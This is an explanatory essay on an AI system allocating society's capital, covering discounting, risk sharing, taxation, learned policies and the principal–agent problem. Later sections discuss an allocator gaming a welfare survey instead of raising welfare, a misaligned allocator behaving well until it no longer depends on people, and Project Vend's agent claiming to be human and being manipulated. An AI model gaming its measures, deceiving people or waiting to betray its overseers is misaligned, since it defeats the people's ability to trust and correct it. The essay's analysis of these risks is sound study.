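Governments already have to choose these numbers. The British Treasury uses a discount rate of 3.5 percent for most public projects. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent review for the Treasury, recommends 3 percent. Freeman and Groom put δ at 0.5 percent, η at 1.25 and growth at 1.5 percent, then subtract half a point for the risk of rare economic disasters. This gives 1.875 percent, which they round up to 2 after comparing it with bond yields, a survey and other countries'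 rules. They then add one point for the risk in a typical project. An allocator that owned everything would have no domestic bond market to compare with. Even with one, Freeman and Groom observe, governments that study the question carefully often reach different answers.

### When people differ in patience

An allocator could ask its principals how patient they are, but combining their answers creates a new problem because the combined discount rate depends on how far ahead the allocator looks. Suppose Alice discounts future well-being at 1 percent a year and Bob at 5 percent, and the allocator weights them equally. Their combined annual rate is about 3 percent for next year and about 2.1 percent over 50 years, and it approaches 1 percent over very long periods. Bob cares so little about the distant future that Alice's view dominates. *Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience*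 (2016) credits the economist Martin Weitzman with the general result that the combined rate converges to the lowest individual rate.

The plan that looks best today will therefore look wrong later. For example, suppose the group owns a forest that it can cut in year 50, for a benefit of 100 to each member, or in year 51, for a benefit of 102.

| | Cut in year 50 | Cut in year 51 |
|---|---|---|
| Value to Alice and Bob together, seen from today | 69.5 | 69.9 |
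| Value to them together, seen from year 50 | 200 | 198.1 |

Today the allocator plans to wait until year 51 to cut the forest. When year 50 comes, it cuts the forest then, although neither Alice nor Bob has changed their mind. Alice always wanted to wait and Bob never did, but Bob's objection barely counted when the date was 50 years away. The same thing could happen to a national savings plan, with each year's allocator promising to invest more from next year.

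Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove that averaging is not to blame. In their setting, everyone evaluates the same stream of consumption, and each person adds up the utility of every period after multiplying it by a constant discount factor for each period of delay. Utility in each period rises smoothly with consumption. They ask for a collective utility function that is twice continuously differentiable and meets two conditions:

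- Unanimity: if everybody finds one stream at least as good as another, so does the group, and if everybody strictly prefers it, the group does too.
- Time consistency: the group's ranking of two streams stays the same if both start one period later, after identical consumption, and doesn't depend on periods in which the streams are identical.

Any such function must use one group member's discount factor. If people with the same discount factor also have the same tastes within each period, the function matches one person's preferences, whatever the others prefer. So a group that respects unanimity and gives weight to people with different discount factors must be time-inconsistent in this sense.

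A compromise discount factor fails because it can violate unanimity. If one person cares only about the first period and another counts all periods equally, their discount factors are 0 and 1. Plan A provides 10 units in each of three periods, and Plan B provides 11, then 4, then 16. The impatient person prefers B because 11 is more than 10, and the patient one prefers it because the total is 31 instead of 30. But an allocator with the average factor of one half values A at 10 + 5 + 2.5 = 17.5 and B at 11 + 2 + 4 = 17, so it would choose A even though both people prefer B.

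Voting doesn't avoid the problem. Jackson and Yariv show that majority votes over such streams can produce cycles, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, unless a majority share the same discount factor.

### Fixing the weights at a starting date

A group can stick to its plans if it lets people's weights change over time. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, point out that Jackson and Yariv's definition of consistency requires a group both to stick to its plans and to rank plans by the same rule at every date. A group that drops the second requirement can still meet the first if it sets the weights once, at a starting date, and then multiplies each person's weight by their discount factor every year.

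In the forest example, Alice and Bob start with equal weights. By year 50 Alice has 87.5 percent of the weight and Bob has 12.5 percent, so the allocator still wants to wait for year 51. This resembles the shift of weight towards the better forecaster when people's beliefs differ, but here Alice gains weight because she is more patient, not because she has been proved right.

Whether this is fair depends on who lives with the result. Millner and Heal imagine identical twins who inherit a fortune at 60 and get equal shares. Ada spends hers quickly while Bertha saves. Ten years later, a planner who ignored the past and still weighted the twins equally would give some of Bertha's savings to Ada. Most people would object, since Ada has already enjoyed spending more. Shifting the weights accounts for each twin's past spending.

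A country that discovers a huge oil deposit is different, because the citizens who decide how much to extract change over time. If the founding generation fixes the weights, people with Bob's impatience have only 2 percent of the weight after a century, though they never had the early consumption that justified Ada's smaller share. The mandate would hold them to the founders' choice even if they were poor or had good reasons to spend that the founders did not foresee. Later generations might benefit from the extra saving, but the people who must consume less to provide it have not agreed to it. Millner and Heal think it more likely that each generation would decide again for itself, which would lead to reversals.

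Millner and Heal also criticise the best-known experiment on the subject, in which Jackson and Yariv had people choose consumption streams for groups whose members had assigned discount factors. Jackson and Yariv classified three quarters of these planners as biased towards the present and fewer than 2 percent as consistent. Millner and Heal object that the planners made one-off choices, which can't show whether they would abandon their own plans. An experimenter would have to let the first period pass and ask them again.

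When people can consume income separately, an allocator can avoid this conflict by giving Ada and Bertha their own accounts and letting each spend at her own pace. The conflict remains only for things they share, such as railways and a stable climate.

### One investor, one attitude to risk

Funding thousands of projects lets an allocator protect people against the failure of any one of them, but not against its own errors, because the same error may affect every project it chooses. Suppose 100 funds each manage 1 percent of a population's capital, and each misjudges its returns by an independent amount with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Many of these errors cancel out, so the error for the whole population has a standard deviation of only 1 point. If a single allocator managed all the capital and made errors of the same size across its whole portfolio, the standard deviation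 would be 10 points.

Real investors copy one another, which weakens the argument. If the funds' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the combined standard deviation is about 5.5 points, so a single allocator whose errors were half as large as a typical fund's would be slightly safer. Better judgement can make up for the lack of independent opinions, but how much better it must be depends on how independent those opinions were. This calculation leaves out the chance that the agent fails.

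Some risks remain even if the allocator judges every project correctly, because a recession hurts most projects at once. Freeman and Groom therefore raise the discount rate from 2 to 3 percent for ordinary projects, but lower it to 1.5 percent for projects that pay off most in bad times, such as pandemic preparedness. A benefit of 100 in twenty years is worth 55 today at 3 percent and 74 at 1.5 percent.

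How much risk to accept is again for people to decide. A standard formula for the share of wealth to put into risky investments is

share = (extra expected return) / (γ × variance),

where γ measures aversion to risk. If risky projects return 4 percentage points more than safe ones on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the share is 1/γ. Alice, with a γ of 1, would put everything into risky projects. Bob, with a γ of 4, would put in a quarter. If they have equal wealth and invest separately, 62.5 percent of their combined money goes into risky projects. An allocator that averages their γ to 2.5 and invests for both puts in only 40 percent, which is too cautious for Alice and too bold for Bob. In a fund of $100 trillion, the difference is $22.5 trillion that new industries would not get.

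The allocator could do better by paying Bob a steady income and letting Alice's rise and fall with the results. Guthmann's constitution of equal distribution would forbid this, so everyone would have to bear the same risk. The Ramsey rule in its usual form adds a further restriction, because it uses one number, η, for both aversion to risk and the lower value of consumption to richer people. A single value of η can't represent a population that is cautious about risk but relaxed about inequality between generations.

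### Agreements made before people know how they will fare

Some risks are worth sharing only while nobody knows who will lose. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) examines whether people should therefore make binding deals before AI transforms the economy, even though they would understand more by waiting.

In its main example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources. Each has a 50 percent chance of gaining a lead so large that it ends up with 10,000 units and the other with 1. If both have logarithmic utility, each values this gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units. Agreeing to split the resources evenly would give each 5,000. Both sides can be right to want this deal because, unlike Alice and Bob's bet on fusion power, it doesn't depend on their disagreeing about the odds.

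The opportunity shrinks as one side becomes more likely to win. With a 90 percent chance of winning, the favourite values the gamble at about 4,000 and gains much less from an even split. Above about 92 percent, it would refuse an even split.

Individuals could make similar deals. Someone who wants a secure income could get it from someone willing to take more risk, in exchange for part of a possible fortune in space. People could also agree that whoever turns out to be right about a moral question gets more resources, with an AI as the judge. But if an AI-run process administers resources for everyone, as an allocator would, individuals have no shares to trade. Forethought notes that they could then exchange only political influence, so most of the insurance would have to come from the mandate.

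People could sign away too much before they understand what it is worth. A person might sell a claim to future resources because they can't imagine wanting more than they have, and later see that this was a mistake even given what they could have known at the time. Forethought distinguishes this from the regret of someone who loses a fair bet. People today can often recover from a bad contract by working, but if machines do all the work, they may never earn the money back.

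Enforcement is also difficult. A country that learns it is about to win has a strong incentive to break the deal, and no court can stop it. Forethought suggests that the two powers could grow at the same pace, so that neither can win by a single betrayal, or build a joint force under AI control to uphold the terms. Both methods would be untested when the countries needed them. Individuals' deals can be hard to enforce too, because courts in most common-law countries generally won't enforce a promise of income from a contract that doesn't exist yet.

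The proposed safeguards include a test of whether people understand a deal before they sign it, a procedure for cancelling deals that were clearly unwise at the time, and a cap on how much people can commit, such as 10 percent of their future resources. A cap can preserve much of the benefit, because most of the gain comes from making sure that the loser isn't left with almost nothing. If the two powers promised each other a tenth of their final resources, the winner would have about 9,000 units and the loser about 1,000. Before the outcome is known, each would value that deal as much as a guaranteed 3,000 units, compared with 100 without a deal and 5,000 with an even split.

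Readers of a forum summary of the paper, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (Forethought and finm, 2026), proposed looser terms. Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested that the parties agree only on general principles and trust wiser successors to interpret them fairly. OscarD preferred building a joint superintelligence, over which both countries have some influence, to dividing resources. This superintelligence would allocate resources for both populations and would be set up while neither knew which would otherwise have won. MichaelDickens replied that if the two countries could cooperate that well, they should agree not to build a superintelligence until there was broad consensus on how to do so safely.

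Deals can also expire. Forethought considers an agreement that covers only the resources useful in the next twenty years or so, with the rest to be negotiated near the end of that period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after thirty years, partly because its signatories didn't know what the continent's resources would be worth. A savings mandate could similarly bind the allocator for long enough to finish a railway but let the next generation reconsider the discount rate. However, whichever side has become stronger by the time of the review can demand better terms, and both sides may start competing for that advantage years before the agreement ends.

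## Dividing the proceeds among people

A savings rule determines how much people may consume in total each year, but not how to divide it among them. Suppose an allocator can choose one of three policies for Alice and Bob. The first gives Alice 10 and Bob 90, the second gives Alice 30 and Bob 50, and the third gives them 35 each.

| Policy (Alice, Bob) | Sum of incomes | Sum of logarithms | Income of the worse-off person |
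|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 90) | **100** | 6.80 | 10 |
| (30, 50) | 80 | **7.31** | 30 |
| (35, 35) | 70 | 7.11 | **35** |

An allocator that maximizes total income picks the first policy. One that maximizes the sum of the logarithms of incomes picks the second, and one that maximizes the worse-off person's income picks the third.

Using logarithms of income favours the second policy because each doubling of income then counts equally. Alice's rise from 10 to 30 therefore matters more than Bob's fall from 90 to 50. People defend this weighting in two ways. Some hold that an extra coin adds less to a rich person's well-being than to a poor person's, which is partly a factual claim that an AI could investigate. Others, called prioritarians, hold that a gain in well-being matters more when it goes to someone badly off, which is a claim no data could settle.

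The three rules correspond to different values of η in one formula, the sum of x^(1 − η)/(1 − η) over everyone, where x is a person's income and η is the aversion to inequality from the Ramsey rule. Setting η to 0 gives the plain sum, values close to 1 give the logarithms, and very large values protect only the worst off. In this example, the first policy scores highest when η is below about 0.53, the second when it is between about 0.53 and 4.5, and the third when it is higher. The median philosopher and the median economist in the climate policy survey would both pick the second, so people with different moderate views can agree on a policy. The extreme rules are harder to accept. For example, an allocator that considered only the worse-off person would choose (35, 35) over (34, 1,000).

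### Why equality usually costs output

The third policy produces 70 in total, compared with 100 under the first. Economists usually attribute such losses to incentives and hidden ability. Income is productivity multiplied by labour, and a government can observe only income.

Suppose Bob produces 10 an hour and Alice 5, and both work eight hours, so they earn 80 and 40. To make them equal, the allocator takes 20 from anyone who earns 80 and gives 20 to anyone who earns 40. Bob now ends up with 60 whether he works eight hours or four, so he works four. Output drops from 120 to 80, and nobody is left to pay for the transfers. If Bob values an hour of free time at 3, the allocator has to leave him at least 12 more than Alice to keep him working eight hours. The most equal division possible is then 66 for Bob and 54 for Alice.

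Real populations include people of every ability, and any tax schedule leads some of them to work less. The economist Emmanuel Saez derived a well-known formula for the best tax rate on the next unit of income:

rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e).

Here G is the value of extra income to people above that income level, compared with its value to the average person. The number a is larger when very high incomes are rarer, and e measures how strongly people's income responds to the share they keep. If G is 0.25, a is 2 and e is 0.25, the best rate is 60 percent. Raising e to 0.5 lowers the best rate to 43 percent.

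An allocator that knew everyone's ability could avoid the problem. It could charge Bob a fixed 20 whatever he earned, so he would gain nothing by pretending to be less able. Both would have 60, and output would stay at 120. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, suggest that advanced AI may make ignorance of people's abilities less of a constraint. But Bob would owe the 20 even if he wanted to leave paid work and become a monk. Governments make little use of taxes on traits that people can't change, although the standard theory recommends them.

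AI could also make incomes harder to interpret. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *Welfare-Opaque Income*, consider AI agents that choose how much people work. A driver whose app pushes her into a 60-hour week looks the same on a tax return as one who wants to work 60 hours. If a higher tax shortens the first driver's week, it does her some good that the usual formula leaves out.

In 4,500 runs, Zhang and colleagues had five current models choose among work schedules. Each schedule listed hours, after-tax income, unmet needs, fatigue and a score. When told to serve the person faithfully, the models always picked the highest-scoring schedule. When the researchers added a conflicting objective, Claude mostly kept to the highest-scoring schedule, GLM mostly moved people towards less work, GPT-mini mostly moved them towards more, and Qwen moved people in both directions. GPT-mini and Qwen mostly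 increased work for low earners. A government that set taxes from income data alone could therefore misjudge who was overworked, depending on which model people used.

### When labour loses its value

If machines do nearly all the work, taxes on wages stop raising much money. Korinek and Lockwood show that the most a labour tax can raise, as a share of output, is

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)),

where α is the share of income that goes to capital and ε measures how readily people change their hours. With ε at 0.5 and a capital share of one third, the maximum is half of output. If the capital share rises to 90 percent, it is under 10 percent of output, and at 99 percent it is about 1.

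The trade-off between equality and output weakens too, because nobody can respond to a tax by cutting back on valuable work. Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing consumption. Suppose Bob owns enough capital to spend 90 and Alice owns enough to spend 10. A consumption tax of 100 percent doubles the price of everything, and the government divides the revenue equally. Bob then consumes 70 and Alice 30. At a tax rate of 900 percent, they consume 54 and 46. The total remains 100, and Bob can't avoid the tax by saving, because he pays the same rate whenever he spends. In their model, a government can get as close to equal consumption as it likes without discouraging investment.

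This makes (50, 50) possible, which changes the choice among the three policies. It has the highest sum of logarithms and the highest minimum, and its plain sum equals that of (10, 90), so the welfare functions no longer lead to sharply different choices. Guthmann's argument that unequal pay loses its purpose once people produce nothing of value is therefore sound as economics. Bob could still object that the capital is his, but he could no longer say that everyone benefits from his keeping it.

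In practice, people would respond to very high consumption taxes by evading them, trading on black markets or making more things at home. If this limits how high the tax can go, the best policy in the model adds a tax on income from capital, which slows growth, so part of the old trade-off returns. The model also assumes that people differ only in their ability to work and their wealth. But someone with an expensive illness needs more than an equal share, and people can exaggerate their needs just as they can hide their abilities.

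In a further stage, closer to the allocator's case, AI systems might own the capital and reinvest most of what they produce, leaving little for human consumers. Korinek and Lockwood treat taxing such systems as a harvesting problem, like deciding how much to cut from a growing tree. In their simplest case, the best yearly tax equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at around 4 percent. The same rule applies to how much a non-profit or government AI should pay out. At 4 percent, if its capital grows from 100 to 120 in a year, it should pay people 4.8 and reinvest 115.2.

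The figure is sensitive to people's preferences. If extra consumption loses value twice as fast as in the simplest case, the payout rises to about 11 percent, or 12.7 out of the 120, because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to wait. The rule covers only the size of the payment, not how to divide it among people, because the model has a single representative consumer.

### A rule chosen by vote

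Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind tried to avoid choosing a welfare function themselves. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), they trained a neural network to find a way of dividing money that people would vote for. They used a public goods game like the four-person investment described earlier, in which a shared fund grows by a factor of 1.6. In each of ten rounds, one player received 10 coins and the other three received between 2 and 10 each. Players chose how much to contribute, and a "referee" divided the fund.

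The network competed with three standard rules. A strict egalitarian rule divides the fund equally. A libertarian rule returns to each player 1.6 times their contribution. A liberal egalitarian rule pays players according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, so nobody gains from having started with more. Suppose the richer player contributes 5 of 10 coins, and each poorer player contributes 2 of 2. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, and the rules divide it as follows. The last column gives the AI rule's share of the vote in the actual contests.

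| Rival rule | Richer player gets | Each poorer player gets | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.4 | 4.4 | 66.2% (513 of 776) |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 3.2 | 60.8% (450 of 740) |
| Liberal egalitarian | 2.5 | 5.0 | 54.5% (951 of 1,744) |

The researchers first trained virtual players to imitate people in earlier games, then trained the network to win the virtual players' votes. New groups of people then played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, and voted on which to use in a last round played for more money. The first three experiments involved 4,776 people.

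The winning rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one, but was harsher on free riders. It paid people roughly according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, and returned almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. The network had no memory, so the rule depended only on the current round, and the researchers could draw it as a simple map.

The AI's rule lost its lead over the liberal egalitarian rule in the more unequal groups. The preprint *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022) reports that the AI's rule got 43.5 percent of the votes when the three poorer players had only 2 coins each. It also reports that people voted mostly, though not only, for the rule they thought would benefit them personally.

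The researchers trained another network on virtual players that maximised their own earnings. When players started with unequal amounts, this network paid mainly the three poorer ones, who had most of the votes. Rich human players soon stopped contributing, which left the poorer players worse off too, and 57.2 percent of the 736 people who tried both rules preferred the original. Designing a good rule therefore required an accurate model of how people react. The original rule also won 62.4 percent of the vote against 61 experienced players who had trained as referees for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. These referees gave the richer player low payouts less readily than the AI did, and they rewarded generous poorer players too little.

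### When the better earner is less popular

In the investment game, everyone gets new coins each round, whatever happened before. The same group later studied a harder problem, in which a planner can run out of resources (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*). The planner had a pool of 200 units to allocate among four people. Each person could keep what they received or return some of it, and every unit returned added 1.4 to the pool, up to a maximum of 200. The game ended early if the pool ran out.

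Simple rules failed. When the planner gave everyone equal amounts, people kept the money, and only 5 percent of games lasted forty rounds. Paying people in proportion to what they had just returned made the pool last longer, but anyone who returned nothing got nothing and could never return anything again. Sixty percent of those games reached the end with at least one person still taking part, but none with all four.

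The researchers then trained a network to maximise the players' total earnings. In the first experiment, with 640 people, groups under the network earned about 150 percent more than groups under the proportional rule and shared the money more equally. The network cut off people who returned nothing, usually for one to five rounds, then made them a generous offer. It also allocated more equally as the pool filled.

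The published version, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (2025), adds results for a simple formula based on what the researchers learned from the network. A share w of the pool goes out equally and the rest in proportion to returns, with w = (pool/200)^22. When the pool is 90 percent full, only about 10 percent of it goes out equally, and when it is full, all of it does. The formula did about as well as the first network. A retrained network then earned more than the formula, with less equal results, but players preferred the formula. They judged it fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation.

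The formula was both simpler and more equal, so the experiment doesn't show which quality people preferred. Either way, an allocator could maximise total income and still be less popular than a cruder rule. It could be trained to maximise popularity instead, but its principals would have to accept a lower income.

All these groups shared one pool. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) covers people who exchange resources only with their neighbours, through many small, overlapping pools. This is more like a real economy, in which a payment to one town affects others only indirectly.

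### Learned tax policies

Other researchers replace the people with software, which lets them test far more policies. In *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022), simulated workers gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses. A planner set the tax rate for each income bracket and shared the revenue equally. The workers learned by trial and error how to respond to each new tax, and the planner learned the same way from their responses.

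In a one-step economy that met the assumptions of Saez's formula, the planner set nearly the same tax rates as the formula. It did better than the formula in a longer simulation of ten tax years. In one world with four workers, according to the 2021 preprint, the learned policy beat the formula by 8 percent on one measure of welfare and by 12 percent on another, even though the workers learned to avoid tax, for instance by shifting income between years.

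The researchers chose those two measures. The first added up the workers' utilities, each divided by the worker's income before tax, so a worker who earned half as much counted twice as much. This reverses the weights that markets tend to produce. The second multiplied total output by a measure of equality that runs from 0 to 1. With only two people, this product is always twice the poorer person's income. Of the three policies, (35, 35) would therefore score highest, although the phrase "balancing equality and productivity" suggests a compromise.

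The learned policies were also strange, and few voters would accept them. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) points out that the tax rates exceeded 50 percent at every income level and reached 80 percent on lower incomes. The AI Economist's creators warned against applying their conclusions to any real economy, and a follow-up on pandemic policy, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), did not endorse using its learned policies either.

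Language models have since taken over both roles. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 American workers with a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. Each worker had an income potential based on census data and a short biography, such as that of an entrepreneur who resents high taxes. Another copy of the model proposed tax rates and received reports of the results. Its best schedule raised the researchers' measure of welfare by 93 percent over actual US federal rates. The researchers also searched around the model's solution and found a schedule, which they label "Saez", that raised welfare by 114 percent. According to the abstract, the model improves on Saez, but in the paper's results Saez scores higher in both settings compared.

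The 93 percent is also much less impressive than it sounds. Simulated workers lost utility if they were dissatisfied with the tax system, and the researchers set the penalty so that being one bracket away from an acceptable rate halved a worker's utility. A planner could therefore score highly by pleasing the characters that the researchers had written. The simulation provides no evidence on how much real people suffer from a tax rate they dislike.

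Karten and colleagues also let the workers elect the planner. In a society of three workers, two kept electing each other and left the third about 25 percent worse off. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare jumped when a good policy won and drifted when a poor one did.

### What winning a vote is worth

The DeepMind vote is better evidence of what people want than most opinion polls. The voters had experienced both rules, though only for a few minutes, and had money at stake. They also had no reason to vote strategically, because each rule's chance of being used in the last round equalled its share of the votes.

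But voters had to choose between two rules and couldn't reject both, and the researchers chose which rules the AI's competed against. A later method reviewed by Tacchetti and colleagues doesn't need researchers to choose the rivals. It starts from a random rule, has people vote between two versions of it, trains a new rule on their votes and repeats the process. After about seven rounds, the resulting rule was more popular than strong rules designed by people. This is a better way to search for a popular rule, but it leaves out most of what makes a government legitimate. Tacchetti and colleagues mention deliberation, institutions and representative leadership, none of which the players had. The players also didn't know that one of the referees was an AI, and the researchers acknowledge that people might have preferred a human had they known.

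Fairness was also simpler in the game because the researchers supplied the coins and decided at random which player would be rich. Real owners say they earned their wealth or that their parents meant them to have it, and other people reply that some of it was stolen. A rule that pays people by the fraction of their coins they contribute does not account for such claims.

The experiments are even weaker evidence about a whole economy. The fund was always multiplied by 1.6, so nobody tested whether the AI could find a good investment. The virtual players predicted real behaviour well in games with four people and a few possible moves, but nobody could model an entire population that accurately under a policy it had never experienced. People might also try to manipulate the rule if they knew their behaviour was training it. Koster and colleagues deny that their results support "AI government"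 and see the method as a way to design policies that elected people may then adopt.

The moderate treatment of the rich player may be the result that transfers worst. Three of the four voters were usually poorer, so a rule that took the rich player's coins could have won by three votes to one. It failed because the rich player could stop contributing, and everyone else then lost money. In an economy where machines do the work and the allocator already holds the capital, a minority would have nothing to withhold. A planner trained to win votes could then treat the minority as the two simulated workers treated the third, and the majority would lose nothing. Koster and colleagues suggest adding protections for minorities to what the AI maximises, similar to the limits constitutions place on elected governments. Such protections would be far more necessary with an allocator than with their referee,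 and a majority would have to agree to them while it still had something to lose.

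## Whether the agent would keep to its mandate

Protections for minorities, like the rest of a mandate, help only if the allocator keeps to them. Economists call the difficulty of ensuring this the principal–agent problem. People use an agent because it knows more or can do more than they can, which also makes it hard for them to check. Shareholders, for example, can see a company's profits but not how much came from the managers' work and how much from luck. Managers whose interests differ from the shareholders' can then work less hard or spend company money on a grander head office. Companies respond by tying managers' pay to results.

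An allocator would not need a salary or want an easy life, but training might give it unintended goals. Its principals would also have to judge it by measurable results, which causes problems even if it has no goals of its own.

### Raising welfare or raising the score

Suppose the allocator's mandate is to raise welfare, and a yearly survey measures welfare by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives. The allocator can spend money on clinics and housing. It can also move the survey from February to June, pay out dividends the week before, reword the question or fill the news with cheerful stories. If a million spent on these tricks raises the average answer more than the same amount spent on clinics, an allocator that maximises the average will spend the money on the tricks.

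This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In a simple model of the damage, the allocator has a budget of 100. Spending an amount a on services produces real welfare of √a. Spending the rest on the survey adds k × √(100 − a) to the reported figure and nothing to real welfare, where k is how good the allocator is at moving the survey relative to helping people. The allocator picks a to make the reported figure as high as possible.

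| k | Spent on services | Real welfare | Reported welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 10 | 3.2 | 31.6 |

Anyone who saw only the last column would think the allocator in the bottom row was the best. If an allocator becomes twice as good at both helping people and swaying surveys, k stays the same and real welfare doubles. Greater ability becomes a problem if swaying surveys turns out to be the easier skill to improve.

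In the earlier example of the pumps, the allocator didn't know what people valued. Here it may know exactly how people are doing, and it has followed the mandate as written. The people who wrote the mandate named the survey as the goal when they meant welfare. They could ban tampering, but they would have to anticipate every trick, and an agent that reasons better than they do will think of more. They need an allocator that treats the survey as evidence of what they want and stops relying on it when it becomes bad evidence. Better wording can't guarantee that, so this is an alignment problem.

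### When an imperfect agent is good enough

Perfect alignment is a demanding standard, and people often delegate without it. They hire financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay, and see doctors who spend less time on them than they would like. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, work out when such delegation makes sense. It depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match the principal's, and its reach, meaning the options and problems it has access to. The principal is uncertain about all three and has to decide based on expected results.

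In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it closed and get nothing. If she always opens it, she gets 2 on average. If Bob decides for her, he can first look into another box, which tells him one of the values that her box doesn't contain. If he wanted exactly what Alice wants, he would leave her box closed whenever he had ruled out the 8, and she would average 2.33. But Bob values every outcome of opening either 4 more or 3 less than she does, with equal probability. He therefore sometimes opens her box when he should leave it closed, or leaves it closed when he should open it. Her average falls to 1.92, which is less than she would get by always opening the box herself.

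An agent's wider reach, meaning its access to more options, can make delegation worthwhile even if the agent keeps some of the gains. Suppose Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Alice can get only one of three boxes at random, with average contents of 2, 0 and −1.67. She leaves the worst one closed and averages 0.67. Bob might get any of those three or two others, worth 2.5 and 5, and averages 1.9. Alice would gain by sending Bob even if he kept 1 every time. An allocator could reach investments that no fund or ministry can organise, but it could also manipulate people in ways that no ministry can. Herrmann and colleagues note that reach can make things much worse.

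Another of their examples doesn't hold up. It is supposed to show that Alice should pay Bob $50 to decide whether to open a box containing −$400, $25, $100 or $225, although his attitude to risk differs from hers. Bob's choices bring in only about $23 on average, so she would lose about $27 on average by hiring him, whereas leaving the box closed costs nothing. The scoring method obscures this because it counts avoided losses in Bob's favor, even though his own fee made those losses larger. The example would work if his fee were $10.

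Herrmann and colleagues' main result is that, for Alice to be better off whichever decision she hands to Bob, she must trust his beliefs completely, even if he shares her values. Whenever she learns that he expects a payoff of at least some amount, she must expect at least that amount too. If his values may differ from hers, she must adopt his ranking of the options once she learns what he believes and wants. They call this near-perfect alignment.

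Delegating one kind of decision takes much less. A forecaster might give a 60 percent chance of rain before every wet day and 40 percent before every dry one. These forecasts are always on the right side of 50 percent, but far too close to it. Alice thinks the chance of rain is 50 percent, and the forecaster can buy a ticket for her that pays $1 if it rains. If the ticket costs 50 cents, the forecaster buys it only before wet days and earns her 25 cents on average. If it costs 90 cents, the forecaster never buys it, even before wet days when it would pay, but Alice wouldn't have bought it either. She can safely leave all such bets to the forecaster, even if she would often dispute the forecaster's judgement.

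Appointing the allocator would come close to handing over everything, since its decisions would range from irrigation to pensions. The theorem doesn't rule this out. Herrmann and colleagues also allow an agent to make some decisions less well than its principal would, as long as it does better on average over the problems it is likely to meet. But a few terrible decisions can dominate an average. Herrmann and colleagues also point out that trial and error, otherwise a good way to learn whom to trust, becomes less useful as the stakes rise.

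### Growth and the risk of ruin

Suppose an allocator adds 2 percentage points to yearly growth. After 50 years, people are about 1.02⁵⁰ = 2.7 times as rich as they would have been otherwise. Suppose the allocator also has a 1 percent chance each year of losing everything for good, through a blunder or a betrayal. The chance of avoiding such a loss for 50 years is 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5 percent.

Expected wealth is 0.605 × 2.7, or about 1.6 times what people would have without the allocator, so someone who cares only about expected wealth should delegate. The same holds for any yearly risk below about 1.96 percent, and the advantage in expected wealth grows over longer periods. Over 500 years, expected wealth is about 130 times as high with the allocator as without it, but people who delegate have less than a 1 percent chance of having anything left.

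Logarithmic utility gives the opposite answer. Each halving of wealth is equally bad, so losing everything is infinitely bad and no amount of growth makes up for it. This is too strict, because even a one-in-a-trillion risk of ruin would rule out delegation. The argument also assumes that people face no risk of ruin without the allocator, which some supporters of delegation would deny.

The answer is more sensible if people would keep something after a failure. If a failure would leave them with half the wealth they would have had without the allocator, the gamble is worth as much to them as a guaranteed 1.38 times that wealth, and they should take it. If it would leave them with a tenth, the gamble is worth only 0.73 times that wealth, and they should refuse. They should accept the gamble only if a failure would leave them with more than about 22 percent.

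People could also keep some of their capital away from the allocator. With the same odds and logarithmic utility, they would do best to hand over about 37 percent of their capital, and doing so would be worth as much to them as a guaranteed 1.12. This works only if a failed allocator can't get at the other 63 percent. A treacherous allocator might be able to, though an incompetent one probably couldn't.

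Both the 2 points and the 1 percent are made up. Economists could check the growth figure after a decade or two, but nobody could measure the yearly risk of ruin that way, because ruin could happen only once. The risk could also change over time. A badly aligned allocator might behave perfectly while it still depended on people, so thirty good years would be weaker evidence of its safety than they seemed.

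### Shops and vending machines

AI agents have so far managed much smaller sums. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. In the first phase it lost money, claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer, and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost. By the second phase, in December 2025, newer models and better tools had made the shop profitable. People could still manipulate the agent, and it still ran into legal trouble, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*.

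Anthropic's partner in the first phase was Andon Labs, which tests AI safety. By August 2025, AI was managing seven real vending machines for the company, with total sales of over $14,000, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The company has since given an agent called Mona a lease, a budget and full authority over a café in Stockholm, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026).

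The company's simulations allow closer comparisons. In the original one, *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), the better early models usually made a profit, but every model had runs in which it forgot orders, misread delivery dates or went into a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovered.

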